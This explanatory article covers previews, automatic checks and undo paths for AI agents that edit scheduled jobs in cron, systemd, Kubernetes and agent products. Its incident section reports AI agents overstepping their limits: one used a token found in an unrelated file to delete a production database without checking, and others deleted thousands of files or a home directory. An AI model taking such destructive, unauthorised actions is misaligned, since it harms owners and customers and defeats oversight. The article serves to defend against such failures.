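# Dry runs, sanity gates and undo for AI agents that edit scheduled jobs

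## What happens when an agent edits a scheduled job?

A scheduled job is an instruction to do something at set times, such as backing up a database every night or sending a report every Monday. A program called a scheduler stores the instruction and starts the work at those times. People have written these instructions by hand for decades, and now AI agents write them too. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. It may add a job because its user wants a morning summary, reschedule a job that clashes with another, or delete one that looks obsolete.

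When an agent edits a scheduled job, the scheduler accepts the new version and the agent reports success, but the edit and any mistake in it usually have no effect until the job next runs. Engineers can preview the change, add an automatic check that can block it, or keep a way to undo it. Which of these helps depends on how schedulers work.

### Cron and its five fields

The best-known scheduler is cron, a background program on Unix and Linux machines. Users list their jobs in a text file called the crontab, one job per line, and cron checks the entries every minute. In *crontab(5)*, Vixie (2012) summarizes each entry as "run this command at this time on this date". An entry starts with a cron expression, five fields that set when the job runs, followed by the command.

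| Position | What it sets | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Minute of the hour | 0 to 59 |
| Second | Hour of the day | 0 to 23 |
| Third | Day of the month | 1 to 31 |
| Fourth | Month of the year | 1 to 12 |
| Fifth | Day of the week | 0 to 7 (0 and 7 both mean Sunday) |

An asterisk stands for every value, so `15 14 1 * *` means 2:15 pm on the first of each month, whatever the weekday. The expression `0 22 * * 1-5` means 10 pm from Monday to Friday.

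In a cron schedule, commas separate list items, hyphens mark ranges and a slash sets a step, so `*/2` in the hour field means every other hour. Steps restart each time the field wraps round, so `*/35` in the minute field runs a job at 0 and 35 minutes past each hour, with alternating gaps of 35 and 25 minutes, rather than every 35 minutes. A job that restricts both day fields runs when either one matches. Cron's `-T` option tests only the syntax of a crontab before installation, so a schedule that is valid but wrong will pass.

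### Other schedulers an agent may meet

Many Linux systems also run systemd, which starts and supervises services. It splits a scheduled job across two files. According to *systemd.timer(5)*, a timer file specifies when to start a matching service file, which defines the work, so `foo.timer` starts `foo.service` by default. The timer can use a calendar time or an interval counted from an event such as the machine's last boot.

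Kubernetes, which runs software in containers across many machines, has an object called a CronJob. Each CronJob is equivalent to one crontab line, according to Kubernetes' *CronJob*, and its schedule uses the same five fields.

Agent products now have their own schedulers. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* compares the three in Claude Code, its coding agent: one belongs to an open session, one runs in the desktop app on the user's machine, and one runs in the cloud. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, spread quickly in early 2026. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of users were connecting it to their messaging platforms, email, calendars and files within weeks of its release. Its built-in scheduler stores jobs, wakes the agent at the right time and can deliver the output to a chat channel, according to OpenClaw's *Automations*. Hermes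 Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, puts all scheduling actions into a single tool that the agent can call, as Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* explains.

These schedulers use the same cron notation but interpret it in different time zones. The expression `0 9 * * 1-5` means 9 am on weekdays, which is local time in a Claude Code session but UTC in a custom schedule for an Anthropic cloud task. Kubernetes uses the local time zone of its controller unless the job names another. According to OpenClaw's *Automation schedules*, OpenClaw interprets a cron expression in its host machine's time zone but treats a one-off timestamp without a zone as UTC. An agent that copies a working expression unchanged from one scheduler to another can therefore move the job by several hours.

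Even when the schedule is correct, some products run jobs only near the scheduled time. Claude Code deliberately starts most recurring session jobs late to spread the load on its servers. Anthropic says the delay can reach half the time between runs, up to 30 minutes.

### The definition, the payload and the runs

A scheduled job's definition is the stored record of its schedule, payload (what the job does when it runs), time zone, identity, permissions, and output destination. A run is one execution of the job, whether the scheduler or a person started it.

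In Kubernetes, a CronJob contains a template from which the system creates a separate object for each run. Editing the CronJob affects only runs that start afterwards. If an agent corrects a bad template at 02:05, a run that began at 02:00 continues with the old version.

Whoever edits a scheduled job's payload decides what it will do under a user's identity, so that identity deserves as much attention as the schedule. Cron runs each command as the user who owns the crontab. Anthropic's cloud tasks act through the user's linked accounts, so a commit or Slack message from a 3 am run carries that user's name.

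A job's definition can also be spread across several places. If a crontab line calls the script `$HOME/bin/monthly`, editing the script changes the job without changing the crontab. For a task in the Claude desktop app, the prompt is in `SKILL.md`, but the schedule, working folder and on/off state are elsewhere. An agent that copies only `SKILL.md` before an edit has therefore backed up only part of the job.

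Payloads differ most in how much they leave undecided until the job runs. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* lists four kinds: a text event for the agent's main session, a message that starts a model turn, a shell command, and a script. Zhu and colleagues similarly divide payloads in their own framework, SemaClaw, into notifications, scripts, agent runs, and a hybrid in which a script gathers data for an agent to interpret. They do this mainly to save money, since a script uses no tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for). The division also matters for safety, because a script does what its code specifies, while in an agent run the model decides how to act from a stored prompt and may decide differently next time.

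A reviewer can predict fairly well what a command that deletes files older than 30 days will do, but if a job's prompt is "clear out backups we no longer need", the agent decides what to delete on each run. Hermes Agent starts a fresh session for every run and uses the user's main model at that time, unless the user has set a model for the job or a default for all scheduled jobs. Switching the main model for an unrelated reason can therefore change how every job that uses it behaves from the next run on, even if nobody has edited the job definitions.

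### What an agent can do to a job

Hermes Agent has the fullest set of operations among these products, and its list serves well as a general one.

| Operation | Immediate effect |
| --- | --- |
| List | Shows the stored jobs and changes nothing |
| Create | Adds a definition |
| Edit | Changes the definition for later runs |
| Pause | Stops scheduled runs but keeps the definition |
| Resume | Puts the job back on its schedule |
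| Run now | Starts a real run outside the schedule |
| Cancel a run | Stops the current run and leaves the schedule alone |
| Delete | Removes the definition |

When an agent lists jobs in OpenClaw, it gets short summaries that leave out the payload and the delivery settings, so an agent that edits from the summary alone hasn't seen them. To see the full definition, it has to fetch the job individually, as OpenClaw's *Manage automations* points out.

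Resuming a paused job can start a run almost immediately. If a recurring Hermes job came due while it was paused, the scheduler makes a catch-up run, a late run to replace the one it missed. Kubernetes starts missed runs immediately if the job has no deadline for late starts. A common way to test a job is to start it by hand with "Run now". This rehearsal run has real effects, so testing a deletion job this way deletes things. In Hermes, a rehearsal run doesn't replace the scheduled run. Deleting a Hermes job also cancels any run in progress.

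Few agents can perform all eight operations. The session scheduler in Claude Code gives Claude tools to create, list and delete jobs, but not to edit them. Claude therefore has to change a job by deleting it and creating another, and if the second step fails, the job is gone. In the desktop app, Claude can create, edit and pause tasks, but the user has to press a button to delete them. Asking Claude to change a nightly job therefore carries different risks in these two parts of the same product.

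### Why an edit differs from an ordinary command

When an agent runs an ordinary command in a terminal, it sees the output within seconds and can try something else if the command fails. The person who asked for the command is often still there. When an agent edits a scheduled job, it gets a response just as quickly, but the response only confirms that the scheduler has stored the change.

An edit to a scheduled job has no effect until the job next runs, which can be as much as five weeks later for a job that runs on the first Monday of each month. By then the conversation that explained the edit is over, and an isolated agent run starts without it. This is why Anthropic tells users of its cloud tasks to write a self-contained prompt that spells out what success looks like.

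The effect of an edit also repeats each time the job runs. Docker's agent framework lets an agent set its own recurring prompts, and writing `every:1s` instead of `every:1h` would mean 3,600 prompts an hour instead of one. Each would typically require a call to the model, so Docker rejects recurring intervals below one minute. Repeated harm is harder to notice when each run does only a little. Some products limit how long this can go on. In Claude Code, for example, recurring session jobs expire after seven days.

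Scheduled jobs often run with nobody watching. OpenClaw treats isolated scheduled runs as unattended, with no one present to clarify or approve. Under Anthropic's rules for cloud tasks, the saved prompt cannot serve as consent for actions during the run. A job can also run at a time its author didn't expect. A desktop task set for 9 am may start at 11 pm if the computer was asleep all day.

The run history may not help much either. Anthropic marks a cloud run "Succeeded" when the session ends without a reported failure, even if Claude couldn't do the work, so a series of successes is weak evidence that an earlier edit was right. The user has to open the transcript to find out whether the work was done.

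### Dry runs, sanity gates and undo paths

A dry run computes what a change or a run would do without storing the change or causing the effects. It may cover only part of a job. For example, when someone creates a job in OpenClaw, the "dry-run preview" shows where the output would be delivered, if anywhere, but not what the job would do.

A sanity gate is an automatic check that must pass before the scheduler stores a change (a write-time gate) or before a run starts (a fire-time gate). Engineers use the term loosely, and no standard defines it. Some use "validation", "preflight checks" or "guardrails" instead, but these terms don't always mean the same thing.

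The form for custom schedules in the Claude desktop app is a write-time gate because it rejects any cron expression that would run more than once an hour. This limit applies only to the form, so Claude can still set a task to run every 30 minutes if the user asks. Hermes Agent has a fire-time gate. Before it starts an agent run, it checks, among other things, that the credentials for the model provider are available and that the delivery target exists. If a check fails, Hermes blocks the run, sends one alert and doesn't call the model. These checks only establish that the job can run, so a job that will delete the wrong files can pass all of them.

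An undo path is the known set of steps that returns a job or its effects to the earlier state, along with the saved data and permissions those steps need. The job and its effects need separate undo paths.

A server makes one backup each night. A job scheduled at `0 2 * * *` (02:00 every day) deletes backups older than 30 days, so about 30 remain. The owner asks an agent to change the schedule so the job runs only on the first Monday of each month. At 10:00 on a Wednesday, the agent writes a new schedule.

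Before the scheduler stores the change, a dry run can list the dates on which the new version would run, and a write-time gate can refuse it. The agent can also save a copy of the old definition so that the edit can be undone, since after the edit that copy may be the only one left.

After the scheduler stores the change, the edited job does nothing until its first run, so restoring the old definition before then reverses the edit completely. That run should come on the first Monday of a month, but if the new schedule is wrong, it may come at 02:00 on Thursday, sixteen hours after the edit. A fire-time gate acts at the end of this wait, when the run is due.

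Cancelling the job during the run saves the backups it hasn't reached yet, but Nous Research warns that cancelling does not roll back what a run has already done. After the run, restoring the old definition changes only later runs, and the deleted backups can be recovered only if another copy exists.

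## What has gone wrong when agents or people changed live systems?

Public accounts of agents damaging live systems mostly concern databases and files. There appears to be no well-documented case of an agent causing harm by editing or deleting a scheduled job, and the closest reported case turned out to have another cause. On 30 March 2026, *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* (Bob, 2026) described a Claude Code user who was losing new code every ten minutes. It attributed the losses to Claude Code running `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes, on a timer. Some people who discussed the report guessed that the user had asked Claude for a recurring job. The user eventually traced the losses to a bug in one of their own tools, which was running on the same machine.

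The better evidence comes from deletions that agents made directly, and from older accidents with cron and with backups.

### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the one its customers relied on, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It deleted the volume, a storage area that works like a disk, that held the database at the cloud hosting company Railway.

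The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the most detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume. It needed an API token, a string that works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's identifier, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

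Railway's account matches on the main points. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found the token on the user's machine and deleted a production volume that nobody had told it to delete. When Crane questioned the agent afterwards, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. That explanation is plausible but uncertain, because a language model's later answer isn't a record of how it chose the action.

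The next morning, a Saturday, customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Recent customers were also missing from the restored database, but Stripe, the company's payment processor, was still billing them.

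More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered it, apparently in full, according to a message Crane posted on 27 April (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

Crane and Railway disagree about the backups. Crane says Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, so one request destroyed both, and he cites a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. Railway's later changes give Crane's criticism some support. In a forum thread, *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, Railway said it was separating backups from volumes so that a deletion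 couldn't destroy both. The off-site copies saved PocketOS, but they fell short of an undo path because Crane could not restore them himself and for two days didn't know whether anyone could.

### Safeguards that the agent bypassed

Railway already had a preview, a check and an undo path for people who used its dashboard. According to Abdelwahab, the dashboard collects proposed changes and shows the differences before applying them. It also asks for confirmation before deleting a project and delays deletion of projects and volumes by 48 hours. The agent called the API directly, and the API's `volumeDelete` command took effect immediately.

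This gap was part of the documented design. Another Railway customer lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Similarly, the hourly limit on schedules in the Claude desktop app applies only to the form. Anyone assessing a scheduler for an agent should therefore test the interface the agent will use.

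Written instructions didn't stop the agent either. PocketOS had put safety rules in its project configuration, and in its reply to Crane the agent quoted one that prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. Read strictly, that rule didn't cover a request to delete a volume. Even a better-worded rule would have worked only if the model followed it, whereas a sanity gate blocks the request whatever the model does. For the same reason, Crane wants enforcement in the API and the token system.

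With a token limited to staging, the agent's wrong guess would probably have produced only an error message. Crane complains that every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that customers can restrict a token to one project or one environment, but concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make this choice obvious. According to Information Age, some critics blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access, and he answered that the agent had found the token by itself. For anyone setting up an agent, there is little practical difference between giving it a token and leaving one where it can find it, because an agent that can read a user's files can use any working token in them.

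Railway responded by extending the 48-hour delay to volume deletions made through the API (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). The delay allows a deletion to be undone but doesn't make it harder to request, so it only helps if someone notices in time. Crane noticed quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of discovering the loss. But if a scheduled job deleted a volume at 02:00 on a Saturday, the delay would end at 02:00 on Monday, before most offices open.

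The delay also protects only against the deletion of a whole volume. In another forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted a group of tables from inside the database asked Railway for the same help PocketOS had received. The customer was told that these were "two very different scenarios", because the PocketOS agent had deleted the volume through Railway's infrastructure. A scheduled clean-up job usually works inside a database or a file system, where a host's protection for whole volumes may not help.

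### Files deleted by a test

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* recounts a developer's September 2026 Reddit report that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. The developer had asked for repairs to software that analysed stock-options data, and had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last one involved rebuilding a test copy that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleared out the old test copy, the deletion followed the junctions and removed the originals.

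The deletion also destroyed the file contents stored in the project's local Git repository. Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore the files, and the developer had no remote copy. Claude Code's undo feature wouldn't have restored them either, because it tracks changes Claude makes with its file-editing tools but not deletions by shell commands, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*.

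This case rests on a single, now-deleted Reddit post, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* uses the word "allegedly" in its headline. But the mechanism is credible and directly relevant to scheduled clean-up jobs. A preview that listed only the folder names would have looked harmless. A useful preview would have had to follow each junction and list the files in the folder it points to.

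Developer Sebastien Guillemot had a similar accident after asking Claude for a script to clean up the temporary files that agents leave behind. The agent tested whether the script would refuse to delete dangerous targets such as his home directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* explains that the check correctly recognised the home directory as dangerous, but the test's cleanup step then deleted the directory because a variable still held its path. Guillemot recovered most of his data from Git, session logs and other traces, but he had no daily backup. The test had access to the real directory, so a mistake in the test code could do as much damage as a mistake in the script.

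### A lost television season

In October 2026, the Swedish channel TV4 postponed the new season of the reality show *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the edited episodes had disappeared. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that Mastiff, the production company, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the season.

TV4 confirms the loss but denies that AI caused it. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the channel first spoke of a technical failure and said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director then denied that an agent had acted on its own, and the channel later attributed the loss to "the human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI". Amazon gave a similar explanation for an earlier incident, an Amazon Web Services outage in December. Fortune (2026) reports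 that the Financial Times linked the outage to changes made by Amazon's coding agent Kiro, while Amazon called it a "user error". Blaming human error reveals little about what the software did, since a person can make the mistake of giving an agent too much access. In the Swedish case, the agent's involvement remains unconfirmed.

The backup failure is better established, because TV4's programme director called it the main problem. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again. Aftonbladet's source said several hundred days of work were lost. A working backup would have saved that work whether a person or an agent had deleted the files.

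### What these cases can say about schedulers

These cases are good evidence that agents misjudge what a deletion will affect and that safeguards can fail to cover the method an agent uses. But all of the deletions took effect immediately, unlike a bad edit to a scheduled job, and most of the owners found out soon afterwards, so the cases are poor evidence of how long a bad schedule would go unnoticed.

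These accounts also don't show how often agents make such mistakes, because owners tend to publicise dramatic losses, while a job that quietly stops running is unlikely to make the news. Controlled tests help somewhat. Information Age mentions a February 2026 preprint in which researchers saw agents take destructive actions on the systems they could reach.

### `crontab -r` and the GitLab backups

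People were losing scheduled jobs long before agents existed. `crontab -e` opens a user's table of scheduled jobs for editing, and `crontab -r` deletes the whole table. The two letters are next to each other on most English keyboards. Baeldung, a programming tutorial site, cautions that typing `r` instead of `e` deletes every entry without warning. The command shows no preview and, in this form, doesn't ask for confirmation.

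Cron doesn't keep a spare copy either. *Crontab Deleted by Mistake*, a first-person account of this accident, explains that `crontab -r` removes the file from disk and that cron detects the change almost at once, so the old schedule doesn't stay in memory. Recovery is easy if the user has saved a copy of the table and may be laborious otherwise. An agent can cause the same loss without `-r` by installing a new table from a file, which replaces the old table and removes any job the agent left out.

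A deleted job also produces no error message, because it no longer runs and so cannot fail. If the table contained a nightly backup, the server keeps running normally, and the owner may not discover that backups have stopped until they need to restore something.

A backup job can be useless even when it is still on the schedule. GitLab, a company that hosts code, had a job meant to copy its main database to remote storage every day. On 31 January 2017, an engineer trying to clear the data on a secondary database server deleted it from the primary server by mistake. The engineer confused the two servers much as an agent might confuse production with staging, although Abdelwahab argues that people know the difference. When GitLab's staff looked for the daily copies, they found none. According to GitLab's postmortem, the backup program was too old for the database and had been stopping with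 an error, and the mail system had been rejecting the alerts. The company restored its data from a snapshot that an engineer had happened to take about six hours earlier, and lost much of what users had added since.

A failure like GitLab's would be worse on the server in the earlier example, where a second job deletes backups older than 30 days. If the nightly backup stopped working and nobody noticed, the clean-up job would keep running and, after about a month, delete the last good copy.

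## What can a dry run show, and what does it miss?

A preview of a schedule edit can be as shallow as a syntax check or as deep as a simulation of the job's work. The five levels below catch different errors, and a bad edit can pass several of them. (`kubectl` is the command-line tool for Kubernetes.)

| Level | Example | Error it can catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parse the expression | `crontab -T proposed.cron` | A schedule that the scheduler cannot read |
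| List the run times | `cronnext`, `systemd-analyze calendar` | A valid schedule with the wrong dates |
| Compare the definitions | `kubectl diff -f prune.yaml` | An unintended change, or a missing job |
| Validate without storing | `kubectl apply --dry-run=server -f prune.yaml` | A definition that the scheduler would refuse |
| Simulate the payload | `find` with `-print` in place of `-delete` | The wrong files |

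### Parsing the expression

On the server in the earlier example, a nightly job deletes backups older than 30 days, and the owner wants it to run only on the first Monday of each month. Suppose the agent changes the schedule from `0 2 * * *` to `0 2 1-7 * 1` on Wednesday 2 December 2026. The new expression looks right because the first Monday always falls between the 1st and the 7th, and the final 1 means Monday.

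The agent saves the proposed crontab as `proposed.cron` and checks its syntax with `crontab -T proposed.cron`. In cronie, the version of cron on Red Hat's systems, this test stops at the first problem, according to *crontab(1)* (Vixie and Dean, 2019), so the agent has to rerun it after each correction. The test would catch an hour of 25, but the new line has valid syntax and passes.

For systemd, `systemd-analyze calendar` checks an expression and writes it out in full. In the examples in Debian's *systemd.time*, `05:40` becomes `*-*-* 05:40:00`, which is 5:40 every morning, but `10-15` becomes `*-10-15 00:00:00`, which is midnight on 15 October. Anyone who had meant 10:15 would notice. According to Debian, the systemd-cron package's `crontab --translate` similarly checks a crontab line and prints it as a systemd timer.

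### Listing the run times

The agent has overlooked cron's either-day rule, under which a job with both day fields restricted runs on any date that matches either one. In January 2027, the day-of-month field matches the 1st to the 7th, and the weekday field matches the Mondays, which are the 4th, 11th, 18th and 25th. The 4th matches both, so the job would run on 10 days. The owner wanted one run, on the 4th. Over the whole of 2027, the job would run 124 times instead of 12.

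The extra runs would leave the owner with fewer backups. With one run a month, the server would hold about 58 or 65 nightly backups just before each clean-up, depending on whether four or five weeks had passed since the last one. The agent's schedule runs the job at least once a week, so the server would never hold more than about 37.

Cronie comes with a program that would have exposed the mistake. `cronnext`, which Migliori, in *cronnext(1)*, documents, can read a crontab file that nobody has installed and print every run in a chosen period:

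```
cronnext -f \
  -t "$(date +%s --date '2027-01-01')" \
  -q "$(date +%s --date '2027-02-01')" proposed.cron
```

The `-t` and `-q` options set the start and end of the period, and `-f` lists all runs between them. The source code of *cronnext* (Migliori, 2016) includes the either-day rule, so the command prints all ten January dates. A person can quickly see the problem from this list, and an automatic check could use it to refuse the edit.

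A dry run that shows only the next run date can miss this error. On 2 December, the next run would be Thursday 3 December, which is obviously wrong. But if the agent made the same edit on the morning of Sunday 3 January, the next run would be Monday 4 January, as the owner wanted, and the error would appear only in the second date, Tuesday 5 January. Claude Code's session scheduler follows the same either-day rule and shows a single next run time, after Claude has created the job. For a monthly job, a list of run dates covering at least two months is safer.

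Cron has no way to require both day fields, so the usual correction moves one of the conditions into the command:

```
0 2 1-7 * * [ "$(date +\%u)" = 1 ] && /usr/local/bin/prune-backups
```

Cron now runs the line on each of the first seven days of the month, and the test in brackets lets the clean-up continue only if the day is a Monday. The backslash is needed because cron turns a plain percent sign into a line break and passes the rest of the line to the command as input, as *crontab(5)* explains. This correction makes the schedule harder to preview because `cronnext` uses only the five time fields. It still lists seven dates for January, and the reviewer has to know that six of those runs will do nothing.

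In systemd the weekday and the date must both match, so the timer needs no extra test:

```
OnCalendar=Mon *-*-01..07 02:00:00
```

From 2 December, `systemd-analyze calendar --iterations=3 "Mon *-*-01..07 02:00:00"` should give 7 December, 4 January and 1 February as the next three runs. The command also catches expired schedules. An expression for a date in 2012 is valid, but the command prints "never" as its next run, according to the source code in systemd's *analyze calendar*.

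Translating a schedule from cron to systemd can cause the opposite mistake. The *crontab(5)* example `30 4 1,15 * 5` runs a job at 4:30 am on the 1st and 15th of each month and every Friday, or 73 times in 2027. An agent that translated it field by field would write `Fri *-*-01,15 04:30:00`, which would run on only four days that year. If the job makes backups, these silent gaps are worse than extra runs.

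### Time zones and clock changes

A list of run times can have the right dates but the wrong hours. In cronie, a line such as `CRON_TZ=Japan` makes cron read the table's times in that zone. Debian's version lacks this feature and handles jobs in a single time zone, according to Debian's *cron*. If an agent moves a table with that line to a Debian server set to UTC, a job meant for 02:00 in Tokyo will run at 11:00 Tokyo time. The preview can be wrong in the same way on a cronie system, because Migliori's 2016 source code calculates run times in the machine's local zone and doesn't apply `CRON_TZ`.

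Hermes Agent lets each job have its own time zone, which removes that problem but can still surprise people in other time zones. Nous Research gives the example of a market update set for 09:00 in New York. It reaches a user in London at 14:00 for most of the year, but at 13:00 during the autumn week between Britain's clock change and the United States'. The same shift will occur for two weeks in March 2027. A preview of the next five runs would usually miss both periods.

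Daylight saving causes a more serious problem at night. On Sunday 14 March 2027, New York's clocks go straight from 02:00 to 03:00, so the original nightly clean-up has no 02:00 at which to run. Cronie's manual pages contradict each other on what happens next. According to *crontab(5)*, cron doesn't run a job whose time the clocks skip, and in autumn it runs a job twice if its time occurs twice. According to *cron(8)* (Vixie, Mašláňová, Dean and colleagues, 2013), if a job is set for a particular time, cron runs it immediately after the clocks skip that time, and runs it only once in autumn.

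The account in *cron(8)* is probably right for current systems. The warning about skipped jobs seems to be left over from 1999, when a Red Hat developer added it to an older cron's manual in response to the Red Hat bug report *cron skips jobs on first day of DST*. In a later support article, *How are cron jobs affected when a Daylight Savings change occurs*, Red Hat also expects exactly one run, but labels that answer unverified. Debian's cron likewise runs a skipped job soon after the change, unless the job has an asterisk in its hour or minute field.

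There is less reason to trust cron's handling of daylight saving time on other systems. The FreeBSD bug report *Contradicting information in crontab(5) and cron(8) about DST* describes the same inconsistency. The NetBSD manual described special handling, but Ferguson (2014) reported that a job had not run, in *cron fails to run job scheduled during change to summer time*. Gieben had scheduled backups between 2 and 3 am and got none on the night of the change (*daylight saving time messes up cron*). Debian and Ubuntu have since fixed that bug.

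A date list doesn't show whether cron will skip the run. Migliori's source code has no special handling for clock changes, so `cronnext` would omit 14 March even if cron made up the run later. The simplest remedy is to schedule daily jobs in UTC or avoid the period between 01:00 and 03:00 local time, which covers the affected hours in most of the United States and western Europe. The corrected clean-up job isn't at risk in New York, since it runs only on Mondays and the clocks change on Sundays.

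### Comparing and validating the definition

An agent may get the schedule right and change something else by accident. Comparing the stored definition with the proposed one reveals this, and for a crontab it takes one line:

```
crontab -l | diff -u - proposed.cron
```

In the output, a minus sign marks a line the edit would remove and a plus sign marks a new one. If the agent has written only its own job to the file, the output will show a minus sign next to every other job before the new table replaces the old one. For OpenClaw, the agent can fetch the full job with `openclaw automations get <jobId>` and compare it with its intended edit.

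For Kubernetes, `kubectl diff -f prune.yaml` shows how applying the file would change the stored CronJob. `kubectl apply --dry-run=server -f prune.yaml` sends the definition to the cluster, which checks it as it would a real request but doesn't store it. This can reveal that the user lacks permission or that the cluster's rules forbid the change. These checks require `server`, because with `--dry-run=client` the tool only prints what it would have sent.

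None of these commands would flag `0 2 1-7 * 1`. The comparison shows which characters changed, but a reviewer must know the either-day rule to see what the change means. The comparison also doesn't cover anything outside the definition, such as a script the job calls.

When an agent adds a job, OpenClaw returns a "dry-run preview" along with the newly created job, so the agent can't use the preview to check the edit before making it. If the preview shows that a report would go to the wrong Slack channel, the agent has to edit, disable or delete the job before its first run. The agent usually has hours to do this with a nightly job, but may not have time with a reminder due in one minute.

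Hermes has a partial answer, which is to store a new job without starting its schedule:

```
hermes cron create "every 1h" "Post the digest" --paused
```

Hermes creates and pauses the job in a single step, so it can't run in between. The user can then read the stored definition and start the schedule with `hermes cron resume`. But a paused job has no next run time, so the agent must work out the run dates another way. Anyone with permission to start jobs can still run it by hand.

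### Simulating the payload

At the deepest level, a dry run works out what the job itself would do. For the clean-up job, the agent can keep the part of the command that selects the files and replace the part that deletes them:

```
find /srv/backups -type f -mtime +30 -print
```

This dry run prints the names of the files that the same command with `-delete` would remove. It reveals a wrong folder or a pattern that also matches the owner's archives, which no check of the schedule could. It works because both versions select files the same way. If the preview used separate code to choose the files, it could come to list different files from the ones the real command deletes.

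The result is true only at the moment of the preview, though. At 10:00 on 2 December this command would probably print nothing, because the old nightly job had removed every expired backup at 02:00. By the first correct run, at 02:00 on Monday 7 December, about five more backups will have passed the limit. The agent should therefore calculate ages as of the next run. Even then it can't foresee files that someone adds or replaces in the meantime, or a nightly backup that fails. A comparison between the stored job and the new version can also go out of date, if another person edits the stored job afterwards.

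A dry run can also succeed under conditions that the real job won't have. Listing files requires less access than deleting them, so the dry run may work under an account that can't delete them. A command that worked in the agent's terminal may fail under cron, which uses `/bin/sh` unless the crontab names another shell and treats percent signs as special characters.

Many jobs run scripts that can't be simulated. A script that charges customers or sends email through an outside company allows a dry run only if the script or the company's service has a test mode. A preview can also be wrong when a script has several steps. If the first step moves files and the second deletes what is left, a preview of the second step will list files that the first would already have moved.

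### Prompts and recorded runs

When a scheduled job runs a prompt such as "clear out backups we no longer need", a preview is weak evidence of what the job will do, because the model may choose differently in the scheduled run. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Good to Go* that sequences of tool calls can diverge even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's output. They give skipped file reads and wrong date formats as examples, but don't measure how often sequences diverge.

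The LOOP Skill Engine is a proposed system that uses the model once for a new periodic task and then repeats what it did. The model carries out the task normally the first time, while the system records every tool call with its result. For example, the model gets the time, calls a weather script for Beijing, and writes the answer to a log.

The engine then checks that the recording contains at least one file write, no error messages, and no calls to `edit_file`, which depends on finding particular text in a file that may have changed. If the recording passes, the engine replaces changing values, such as the time and the weather, with placeholders. It replaces the longest match first, so "Beijing, sunny, 25C" becomes one placeholder even if "Beijing" is also a result on its own. On later runs, the engine fills in the placeholders and repeats the calls in order without using a model. If the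 recording fails, the model keeps doing the task each time.

Wang and colleagues replayed one recording 100 times and got the same sequence of tool calls every time. On the weather task, a replay took 0.90 seconds on average, compared with 7.82 seconds for a run with the model. They report token savings over a month of 99.85% for a task that runs every half hour and 93% for a daily one. These savings appear to be projections rather than measurements, because every row of their table works out to exactly 500 tokens per run with the model.

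The "99% success" in the paper's title has little support. Wang and colleagues don't report how many tasks succeeded or failed. By their formula, if every replay works, the chance that every run is correct equals the chance that the first one is, and any mistake in the first run would be repeated. They also prove that the number and order of steps stay the same, but they assume that all the recorded tools behave deterministically, and an online weather service doesn't.

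As a preview, the method lets a reviewer read the recorded steps before the second run, but the first run still has real effects. The method would also suit the clean-up job poorly. The engine can't follow a condition such as "stop if last night's backup is missing", and it doesn't check whether a tool's output still makes sense. It also seems to insert placeholders only into file writes, so a recorded deletion command would probably name the same old files every time.

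A simpler way to make the actions predictable is to have the agent write a script, which a person can read and simulate before scheduling it. Hermes supports this with jobs that run a script without calling a model. Its agent chooses that mode by itself for simple alerts, such as a warning when memory use exceeds 85%. A script, unlike a LOOP recording, can include conditions, but it can only follow rules that someone wrote in advance.

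### "Run now" is a rehearsal run

Several products let users test a job by running it immediately. CustomGPT, a service for building agents, has a "Try in chat" button that sends the saved prompt straight away so the user can check that it works, according to *Manage your scheduled tasks*. Debian's cron has an `-N` option that runs cron jobs immediately and then exits, which its manual recommends for tests. These tests actually run the job, so if the prompt tells the agent to email a customer, the customer gets the email.

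A rehearsal run can find faults that a dry run can't, such as an expired password, a missing program or a failed delivery. In OpenClaw, `openclaw automations run <jobId> --wait` starts the job and reports success only if the whole run succeeds, normally including delivery. As in Hermes, the rehearsal is an extra run. An extra run is harmless for a job that summarises the news, and a user can send the first summary to a private channel.

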